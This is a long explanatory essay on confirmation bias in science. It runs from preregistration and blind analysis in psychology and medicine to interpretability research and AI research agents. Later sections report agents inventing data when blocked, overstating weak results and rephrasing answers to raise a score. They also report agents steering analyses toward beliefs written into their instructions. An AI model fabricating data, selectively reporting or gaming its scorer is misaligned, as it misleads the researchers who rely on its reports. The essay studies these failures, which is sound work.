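By the early 2010s, many psychologists also suspected that bias entered during analysis. They usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The 5% figure applies to a single test. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of finding at least one significant result. Trying different outcomes or analyses until a result is significant is called p-hacking. Presenting that result as if it had been predicted is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

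In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated researchers who had four ordinary options: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after a first look at the data, adjusting for gender, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. Although there was no real effect, 61% of these simulated researchers could report a significant one.

Haeffel (2022) pointed out in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* that nearly all the hypotheses in psychology papers turn out to be supported. Either nearly all the theories are correct or the literature favours positive findings, and attempts to repeat the work point to the second explanation. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The tests were large enough to detect nearly any effect of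 the original size, and 151 of the claims (55%) were replicated.

Preregistration is meant to take away these freedoms. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a nap improves memory for a list of words. Before collecting data, the psychologist writes down the prediction, the number of participants, the rule for excluding people (such as those who never fell asleep), the statistical test and the result that would count against the prediction. A public registry stores the plan with a date. After the experiment, the psychologist runs the planned test and reports the result, whatever it is. The psychologist can run further analyses but has to label them exploratory in the paper.

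This leaves journals free to reject the paper if the nap makes no difference. Registered reports, which psychology journals introduced in 2013, address that as well. The psychologist submits the introduction and methods to a journal before collecting data, so reviewers can ask for a better control group or a larger sample while the design can still change. If they are satisfied, the journal accepts the paper in principle and promises to publish it whatever the result. Once the study is done, the reviewers read the full paper to check that the psychologist followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data, but they may not reject it because the result is dull or unwelcome. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe the format as a remedy for several reporting and publication biases, though not a universal cure for results that fail to replicate.

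Journals still select studies, but before anyone knows the outcome. In *Registered Reports* (2014), Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens described a journal special issue that worked this way. They received 36 preliminary proposals, encouraged 24 and accepted 14.

### Blinding the data instead

A psychologist who writes a plan before collecting data cannot anticipate every problem. A third of the nappers might misread the instructions, or so many memory scores might reach the maximum that the planned test no longer suits the data. The psychologist must then either run a poor analysis or depart from the plan after seeing the results.

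The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter (2015) proposed that the biological and social sciences guard against bias with blind analysis, which was already routine in parts of physics. In remarks that Inside Higher Ed quoted, they listed motives that could distort an analysis, including the wish to refute a competitor, to be first with a discovery or to avoid publishing something odd. They added that a mentor who only wants to help a student write a strong thesis can be biased in the same way.

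Blind analysis needs at least two parties, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains. A data manager alters the data, and an analyst uses the altered version to decide how to handle outliers, which participants to exclude and which test to run. Once the analyst has committed to these choices, the data manager releases the real data and the analyst runs the same analysis on them.

Different ways of altering the data hide different things. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the nappers recalled an average of 14 words and the others 12.

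The data manager could add random noise to each person's score. This disguises individual scores but does little to hide group averages, because independent errors largely cancel out. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 words would make individual scores almost meaningless, yet it would shift the average of a 100-person group by only about one word (10/√100), so a large effect would still be visible.

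Shifting a whole group's scores works better. If the data manager secretly subtracts five words from every napper's score, the analyst sees averages of 9 and 12 and cannot infer the true difference. Physicists use the same kind of hidden offset, here applied to one condition.

The data manager could also scramble the condition labels, so that the analyst would see averages of 14 and 12 without knowing which group had napped. That protects against a preference for naps, but an analyst who wants a significant, publishable difference in either direction can still see the two-word gap and choose exclusions that widen it. To hide the gap, the data manager has to shuffle the scores among all 200 participants. This breaks the link between napping and memory but leaves unchanged the overall spread of the scores, the outliers and the missing values.

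The method is practical because it preserves everything except the effect of interest. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, worked out suitable alterations for three replication studies. They argued that the original researchers and the replicators could then settle questions about outliers and data quality before either side knew whom the answer would favour.

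However, blinding does not record when a hypothesis was formed, so a psychologist who blinds the analysis without preregistering a prediction can still claim, after unblinding, to have predicted whatever result appeared. Researchers can combine the two methods by registering the prediction first and then finalizing the analysis on blinded data.

### Evidence from patients rated twice

The best evidence that hiding information changes results comes from medicine. In some randomised trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. The patients and treatments are therefore the same in both assessments, whereas most comparisons between blinded and unblinded research involve different studies, which may differ in many other ways.

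Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), pooled 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the outcomes. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. For each assessor in each trial, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. They divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one.

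On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors with the average bias would find about 0.51 (0.80 × 0.64), and the treatment would seem to roughly halve the odds of failure. Including trials published up to 2024 lowers the average exaggeration from 36% to 29%, with a plausible range of 8% to 45%.

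The unblinded assessors rated both groups more favorably than the blinded assessors did, recording 35% fewer failures among treated patients but only 18% fewer among controls. In the median trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the two assessors. In the trials with suitable data, the assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, so high agreement does not rule out a serious bias in the conclusion.

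The blinded and unblinded assessors sometimes differed in more than their knowledge of the treatment. In one trial, an unblinded clinician inspected facial folds in person while the blinded evaluators looked at photographs. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked for five such complications and found at least one in every trial, although none clearly accounted for the result. The size of the bias also varied widely, and its direction was sometimes reversed. In a trial comparing oral and intravenous versions of a drug for an eye infection, the unblinded assessors favoured the older, intravenous version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advised against using the average bias to correct any individual trial.

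Bias should matter less when an outcome leaves little room for judgement, as death does. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four analyses that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and found that blinding the assessors had almost no effect (a ratio of 1.01). Those analyses compared different trials with one another. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) rated the certainty of such comparisons as low, and that of comparisons within the same trial as moderate. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' data, the bias was greater for more subjective outcomes, but that trend could have been due to chance.

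These trials tested the blinding of people who rate patients, not of people who choose statistical methods. They are still relevant to interpretability, where an analyst often has to decide whether an attention pattern fits a label such as "name mover". They provide less evidence about whether blinding would improve the choice of a metric.

### Fewer positive results

Evidence about preregistration is less direct. If researchers had been selecting analyses to get positive results, positive results should become rarer when they can no longer do so.

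In psychology, positive results are much rarer in registered reports than in ordinary papers. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. Only 44% of the registered reports reported full or partial support for that hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers.

Some of the difference must come from the kinds of study. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* (2019), an earlier count presented at a conference, had nearly the same totals and separated new research from replications. About two thirds of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted, while none of the ordinary papers were. But only 54% of the 26 registered reports of new research had positive results, so replications cannot explain most of the gap. Psychologists may also choose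 registered reports for riskier predictions, since they know the journal will publish the result even if the prediction fails.

The comparison also cannot separate the two effects of a registered report, which restricts the analyst and stops the journal from rejecting negative results. Plain preregistration restricts only the analyst, so studies that used it give a hint of how much that part contributes. Among 193 preregistered psychology studies, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% among 193 unregistered studies on similar topics. The preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more than twice as likely to justify their sample size with a calculation. Larger studies detect more real effects, which could have offset a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. Either p-hacking was less common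 in these studies than psychologists feared, or plain preregistration did little to prevent it.

In medicine, a 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none had registered in advance and 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onward had registered, and only two reported such a benefit.

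Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, Kaplan and Irvin argued, researchers could have presented these benefits as the main results, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. They also found that about 60% of the trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so a shift away from placebos does not explain the lower success rate. Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation, because nearly all trials of this size are published.

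Other changes are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute was more directly involved in designing the later trials. The later trials also measured different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, but only four of the 25 later trials had a main outcome of that kind. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events, successes still fell from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21, so the change in outcomes explains at most part of the decline.

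In cancer research, however, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were at least as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after adjusting for sample size, blinding and industry funding. Companies may have been quicker to register the trials they expected to succeed. Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration had caused the decline in positive results among heart trials.

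### An experiment with 120 teams

Unlike these comparisons, *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), by Alexandra Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, assigned researchers to one method or the other. The project asked 120 teams of researchers to use the same data to test whether religious people report greater well-being, and whether this depends on how normal it is to be religious in their country. Sixty-one teams preregistered an analysis before receiving the data. The other 59 developed their analyses on an altered version of the data, then applied them to the real data.

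The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and those that did changed fewer things. The results were 71 times as probable if blinding reduces deviations as if it does not (a Bayes factor of 71). Blinding did not save time, although Sarafoglou and colleagues had expected it to, since a blinded team could write its analysis once instead of first describing it in the abstract. The evidence favoured equal workloads by a factor of 13, and it was inconclusive on whether the teams found blinding less effortful.

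The blinded teams deviated less from their plans, as one would expect, since they could see the structure of the data before committing to an analysis. Fewer deviations help readers, who cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a self-serving one, but they do not necessarily mean less bias. The experiment cannot show how much blinding or preregistration improves on ordinary analysis, because every team used one or the other, and nobody knew the correct answers in advance.

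The first question also left little room for bias to change the answer. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* describes the relation as much debated, but 117 of the 120 teams found a positive relation. Bias would be easier to detect in data that could plausibly support either answer.

### The case against preregistration

Critics object that many preregistered plans are too vague to restrict anyone. A plan to "test whether naps improve memory", for example, leaves open the choice of memory test, exclusions and statistics. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, warns that a preregistration without an analysis plan does not protect against p-hacking. It advises registering the analysis code itself, after trying it on simulated data or a test run, together with the criteria for success and failure. This answers the objection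 for studies whose analysis is simple enough to program in advance, and blinding helps with the others.

In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues compared preregistered psychology papers with the original plans and found that researchers often departed from their plans and seldom disclosed every departure. Defenders of preregistration reply that nobody could have discovered these departures without the plans, and that departures can be harmless if researchers report them. For example, the researchers who compared 193 pairs of studies had planned to count predictions of no effect, but left them out after realising that including them made the two groups hard to compare. They disclosed the change and reported the result both ways, and it was practically the same.

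A deeper objection is that preregistration does not improve the ideas being tested. In 2020 Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued that preregistration adds little to a good theory, which already dictates what to predict and how to test it, and does not improve a poor one. Haeffel likewise called for better theories and for experiments that test rival explanations against each other. Supporters of preregistration mostly concede the point about weak theory. A dated plan can show that a prediction came before the result, but not that the prediction followed from a theory or that its failure would have been informative. Still, readers who cannot watch the researchers work benefit from knowing which came first, even when the theory is good.

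A prominent defence of these methods drew criticism over its own preregistration. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues, including several leading advocates of open science, published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had found 16 new effects, confirmed them in large preregistered studies, and then each tried to replicate all 16. The paper reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited practices such as preregistration and large samples.

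Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer questioned both the 86% figure and the claim that the recommended practices explained it. According to Spiegeloog, a magazine at the University of Amsterdam, the figure was the share of all individual replication attempts that were statistically significant, whereas earlier projects had counted the share of effects that replicated. The paper's supplement also reports a lower figure of 71%, which is the share of independent replications that fell within the confidence interval of the confirmatory study. The project had no comparison group working without the recommended practices, so it could not show that those practices caused the high rate.

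The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments but not the analysis behind the claim in the title, which the paper described as preregistered. In the retraction notice, the journal also raised concerns that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but disputed the other concerns. Bak-Coleman and Devezer found the discrepancy by comparing the article with the project's public, dated records.

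## How do interpretability studies go wrong, with human and with AI researchers?

Interpretability questions often have no single right answer, unlike the question of whether a nap improves memory for a list of words, which has one even if psychologists disagree about how to analyse the data. Several explanations of a model can fit the same experiments, so an analyst who favours one may find good evidence for it without making a mistake.

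### Why one model can support several explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats interpretability as statistical inference, describes a tiny model for which three different circuits pass the same test. The model's input is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1, so the model always repeats its input. To test whether a circuit explains this, researchers usually switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes perfectly, as do the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both.

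A preference for simple explanations doesn't help researchers choose between a circuit containing only A and one containing only B, and it rules out the best answer, the circuit containing both. If a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the whole model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. An analyst who expected A to produce the output could test A, get a perfect score and stop, without making an error at any step. In a large network, researchers may not know beforehand which interventions would reveal the other pathway.

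The evidence in an interpretability study can fit more than one account of what a component does, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a masculine or feminine article, and a neuron makes it choose the masculine "el". If every doctor in the example texts is a man and every man is a doctor, the texts cannot show whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would mean the model is stereotyping, or to men, which would mean it is translating correctly. A developer who would rather not find a biased model could pick the second reading.

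Such ambiguity also occurs in real networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on simple logical functions. They found several perfect circuits in a network and several interpretations of each circuit, and the number grew quickly with network size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* itself found signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some inevitably produce almost the same output.

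*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in ordinary language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other texts also gave completely different results for the same neurons.

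Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can change a conclusion. The study used GPT-2 Small and the Mary and John task, and varied seven choices, including the search method, how components were switched off, the metric and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the preregistered threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contributed most and how many components were involved.

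Two combinations of settings picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, credited a large set of components mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28%, credited a small set mainly in the late layers. An analyst who expected either answer could reach it with settings that a reviewer would accept.

Some of this disagreement comes only from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only which layers they credited, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, against 38.2% for random circuits. The search methods therefore found something real, but their results still sometimes conflicted. The choice of metric caused the most disagreement. Changing the sample of prompts caused almost none, so an analyst who repeated one analysis on fresh prompts would probably not have noticed the conflict.

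The median pair of circuits in Mahale's study shared only 4% of their connections, and a separate check of what the circuits did found almost no agreement beyond chance. These results count against the objection that different circuits may be interchangeable parts of the same mechanism, in which case it would matter little which one an analyst reports. The study covered only one small model and one task, and one metric accounted for about half of the surviving circuits, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

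### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures so many spots that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random ones. When this network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. Other researchers have used most of the field's methods to get plausible findings from random networks. Heat maps of the important parts of an image can still look sensible, sparse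 autoencoders find features that people can name, and some causal methods find an algorithm.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn which ones go with positive or negative sentiment. The probe can therefore detect sentiment information that the network never learned to represent.

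*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. Estimation error is variation in results between samples, random seeds or settings, including chance findings like the salmon's. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly, for example when a researcher looks for a small circuit but the computation is spread over the whole network. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth kind is a mismatch between measure and claim, as when a researcher reports that a network computes a property because a probe can decode it.

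All four can mislead an analyst who has no preference, but non-identifiability gives a biased analyst the most room to influence the result, because they can choose among explanations that no experiment so far contradicts. A biased analyst can also exploit estimation error if they can rerun an analysis and keep the run they like best. An unbiased analyst would make both kinds of error, but would have no reason to make them all in the favoured direction.

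Misspecification and mismatch mostly mislead everyone alike. Even perfect blinding won't correct an analyst who thinks that a successful probe proves computation. The analyst can still bias the report by playing down a poor fit or choosing the stronger of two verbs, but the remedy for misspecification and mismatch is a better measure or a more modest claim.

#### Testing against a randomised network

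A null model is a control with no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. To use one, researchers analyse the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then randomise the weights *B* times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If a trained network scores higher than all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

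The test removed some apparent findings. Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 versions of the network with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because the test measures only what training adds, and much of that information comes in with the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

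A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how a small language model, Pythia-160M, represented their names. The model's initial representation of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and were clearly better by the end. The model does seem to build up some knowledge of geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

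In that experiment, the null model kept the learned word representations and randomised everything else. A fully random network would have been easier to beat, so an analyst can also influence the result through the choice of null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report this choice, and concedes that its framework cannot stop anyone from setting up a question so that a favoured explanation wins. A null model also does not settle non-identifiability, because the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B could both beat a random network.

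### An agent that seemed to match the experts

Haklay and colleagues, whose agent studied head 9.9, wanted a way to tell whether such an agent's explanations were right. They collected six circuits that people had already explained, ranging in size from 8 to 64 attention heads. Two performed the Mary and John task, in different models. The other four performed one task each: predicting a year later than a given one, completing acronyms, naming the colour of an object and recalling what was in a box.

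The agent analysed every component three times, making 6,382 tool calls in all. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, then grouped the components by function. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to a published description. The agent rarely reproduced a published analysis exactly but looked competitive overall.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5 had to choose from a short list. The circuits had between two and seven groups of components, so a vague explanation could still lead to the right one. Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. This simpler system did about as well as the agent. They still preferred the agent's method because it tested its hypotheses on new sentences, but a score based on the final answer doesn't reflect that testing.

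The published explanations were not always reliable either. The "previous token" label for head 2.6 fitted only 42% of the texts, so the judge could have marked the agent wrong for describing that head accurately.

In the circuit that tracks the contents of boxes, the original researchers had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which should look up the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found large differences between them, despite the shared label. One attended most to the correct object in 90% of the examples, another in only 2%, and 28 of the 40 in fewer than half. Some of these 28 may still help, since the prompts mention many objects and a head can contribute without attending mainly to the right one.

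None of this proves that the original researchers were biased. They may have paid less attention to exceptions because they expected the group of heads to share a function, or they may have used a sensible average or a different set of prompts. Finding out would require knowing which other labels they considered and why they dropped them.

Haklay and colleagues then used their swapping test, which does not rely on published labels. In all five circuits they tested this way, the agent's groupings scored lower on average than the experts' but clearly higher than random ones. The agent had found some real structure, but less than its agreement with the literature had suggested.

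#### Memory and guessing

When Claude listed the heads in the Mary and John circuit from memory, it correctly named the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads, but it added two heads to the three published duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recognised the circuit, so it may have known the expected answer even without the list it was given.

The agent's explanations gave little sign that the model behind it already knew most of the published answer. The agent mostly avoided the published terms and did not reproduce the published account perfectly. The single-pass system did use a published term, describing head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Haklay and colleagues warned that researchers could easily miss such memorization unless they test for it directly.

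Claude repeatedly said that it did not recognise the box-tracking task and could not name any heads in the circuit. But it described a plausible method, in which the model links each object to its box, then finds the box in the question and copies out its object. This resembles the published account. The task has only a few sensible solutions, so a well-informed guess can come close without any memory of the paper or any look inside the model.

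#### The noise test

To find out whether the agent was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them. They shuffled each set of results at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

When the noise level α is 0, the agent sees the true results, and when it is 1, the agent sees only shuffled ones. The experiment tested seven noise levels on the Mary and John task, with three runs at each level. For both the agent and the single-pass system, accuracy hardly changed up to about α = 0.7 and then dropped sharply.

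The drop shows that memory alone cannot explain the agent's success, since an agent that only recited the paper would have done equally well with meaningless data. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. According to Haklay and colleagues, the agent may have filled gaps from memory when the results were poor, or it may have recovered the true pattern despite the noise.

The second reading is plausible because shuffling does not hide a pattern that recurs across sentences. Suppose head 9.9 gives 0.81 of its attention to the recipient's name. At α = 0.7, the attention on the name falls to about 0.24 (0.3 × 0.81), while the shuffled copy puts about 0.57 on a random word. In one sentence, the random word looks more important. But if the shuffle differs each time, the false peak moves from sentence to sentence while the smaller true peak stays on the recipient, and an agent comparing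 ten sentences could notice this. At α = 0.9, the true peak is only about 0.08, which is much easier to miss.

Neither reading establishes confirmation bias. If Claude remembered the answer and repeated it, that was recall. It would be confirmation bias if the memory changed which experiments the agent ran, or led it to read ambiguous results as support for that answer. The Mary and John task is a poor test of this because the answer the agent expects is also largely correct. A better test would be to give the agent a false expectation and check whether it follows the data.

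### Agents tested on circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as tracking what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The program shows what each component is for, and the circuits are too obscure for an agent to have read much about them.

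Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention to test it. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. They ran HyVE with four language models. The best at assigning components to one of five broad roles was right for 79% of them, and the best at describing the whole task was right 83% of the time.

For the three strongest models, nearly all hypotheses followed from the agent's observations, and most failures came in testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93% of its code without errors but designed weaker tests. Code failures are ordinary errors, unrelated to what the agent expected.

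Weak tests are harder to classify, because people with confirmation bias often design them, but so do people who haven't thought of a better test. In one case, the agent proposed that a component recognised spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to disable parts of the component and see whether spam detection got worse. Detection would probably get worse whether or not the component combined anything, so the test could support the hypothesis but hardly refute it.

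Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without requiring it to follow HyVE's procedure. It intervened on the model in 15 cases, only observed it in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. It still identified the overall task in 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that an agent investigated the model. Barez and colleagues also note that agents can often work from a model's behaviour alone, and that one recent tool for reading activations gave them no clear advantage.

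The agents' errors varied. Khan and colleagues tested three of the models on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Some of the circuit's ten components look important under the logit lens but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it treated a sign of the right answer in a component's output as proof that the component helped to produce that answer. It may also have expected every component in a circuit to do something, but the experiment did not vary what the agents expected.

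Other agents also do better at finding correlations than causes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on searching 131,072 sparse autoencoder features for the one that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for finding features that respond to the concept and not to similar texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. On whether strengthening the feature made the model write about the concept, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents often designed good comparisons but misread the measurements. The benchmark did not examine whether these misreadings tended to favour the answer an agent already held, which would make them confirmation bias rather than plain error.

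### Reports of overselling

Interpretability researchers see confirmation bias as a problem for humans as well as AIs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research" and recommends checking insights against an objective task.

The clearest complaints about agents come from *You and Your Research Agent*, which describes several months of working with them at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Staff there found the agents "biased toward optimism". An agent that could not download a data set might invent data showing the expected trend, and explain that it was doing so because it was blocked. Agents overstated poor results, for example by calling a weak classification score "meaningful signal" or building the write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. They also accepted results that were too good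 to be true, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug.

Highlighting the one success in a hundred is selective reporting and fits the definition of confirmation bias. Inventing data is fabrication, even if an expectation shaped the data. Accepting a bug as a breakthrough could be carelessness, but it would count as bias if the agent searched harder for bugs after disappointing results than after exciting ones. Goodfire does not report that comparison. Its account also gives no rates, dates from 2025 and covers models that newer ones have since replaced. Goodfire expected many of these behaviours to fade as models improved, and meanwhile used a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

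Tan described a related failure, in which an agent "validated" a component without running an experiment, only checking whether the component was on the list the agent had started with. That check would confirm any hypothesis, but the failure looks more like a misunderstanding of validation than a preference for one answer.

Sometimes an agent seems attached to a hypothesis because of how researchers score it. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to explain sparse autoencoder features and gave it tools for trying to disprove its own hypotheses. It kept refining bad hypotheses instead of starting again, and sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its answer 45 times in pursuit of a 2% better score, without investigating further.

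Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the agent's explanations and also did the scoring. It used each explanation to predict where the feature would be active, which favoured short, broad descriptions. For one feature, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one of the tests, while a human expert's fuller explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Across 27 features, the human experts averaged 68%, the agent 82% and an existing automatic method 84%. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations came to resemble those of the automatic method, because the score rewarded that style.

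The agent also rarely used its tool for testing a feature's effect on the model's output, since the results did not raise its score. It was trying to raise that score, and there is no sign that it favoured any particular explanation of a feature. Hiding the score until the explanation was final would have prevented the 45 rephrasings, but "so far" would still have scored higher than the more complete answer.

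## Do AI agents steer analyses toward the conclusions they expect?

The best controlled evidence on this question comes from outside interpretability. Researchers have given AI agents survey, medical and economic data, varied the belief or the request in the instructions, and compared the conclusions. Data analysis suits such experiments because researchers can change what the agent expects without changing the data, and an agent can finish a study in minutes. For one data set, on immigration and welfare, researchers can also compare the agents with dozens of human teams.

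### The same data with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each question had one large data set. The immigration data, for example, covered about 152,000 people surveyed between 1985 and 2016.

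Each question had two opposing belief prompts. On immigration, one described a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks the evidence generally shows that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wants looser laws and thinks immigration may even increase that support. Both prompts included encouragement for the agent to trust its own judgment about which findings were most credible, and both ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously, with no request for a particular result.

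Twenty agents received each belief, for a total of 160. Each agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. Each model had its own combination of outcome, measure of immigration, countries, years, adjustments and method. The agent could look back at all its earlier results before designing the next ten models. At the end it picked one of its 100 models as the headline finding.

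The agents' main findings followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, 42 human teams had already analysed the same data, and Miao and colleagues sorted them into two camps by how strongly they had believed beforehand that immigration reduces support for welfare. For each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two human camps' estimates of the change in support differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The two camps of agents differed by 2.0 points in the same direction, or 72% of the human gap.

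The disagreement among agents also looked more statistically certain than the disagreement among humans. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant when its Z-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. The average Z-statistics of the two human camps differed by 0.6, while those of the two agent camps differed by 5.7.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, 0.8 points apart. An impartial analyst might find a chance pattern in shuffled data, but it would not depend on their politics. The difference was less than half the gap on the real data, perhaps because the real data contained more relationships to choose from.

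### How the gap opened

The software recorded every statistical model, so Miao and colleagues could see when the beliefs took effect. They split the final gap into two parts. Exploration is the change in the gap from round one to round ten, measured on the average model in each round. Selection is the further change when each agent picks its headline finding.

In round one, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them then grew as they saw their results and decided what to try next. It widened again at the end, because the agents picked findings that fitted their beliefs better than their own round-ten average did. The growth over the rounds and the final selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

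The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration worked. Both measures are reasonable, but analyses that used the share of residents born abroad mostly found that immigration had a negative effect on support for welfare, while those that used recent migration tended to find a positive one. The odds of using recent migration were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

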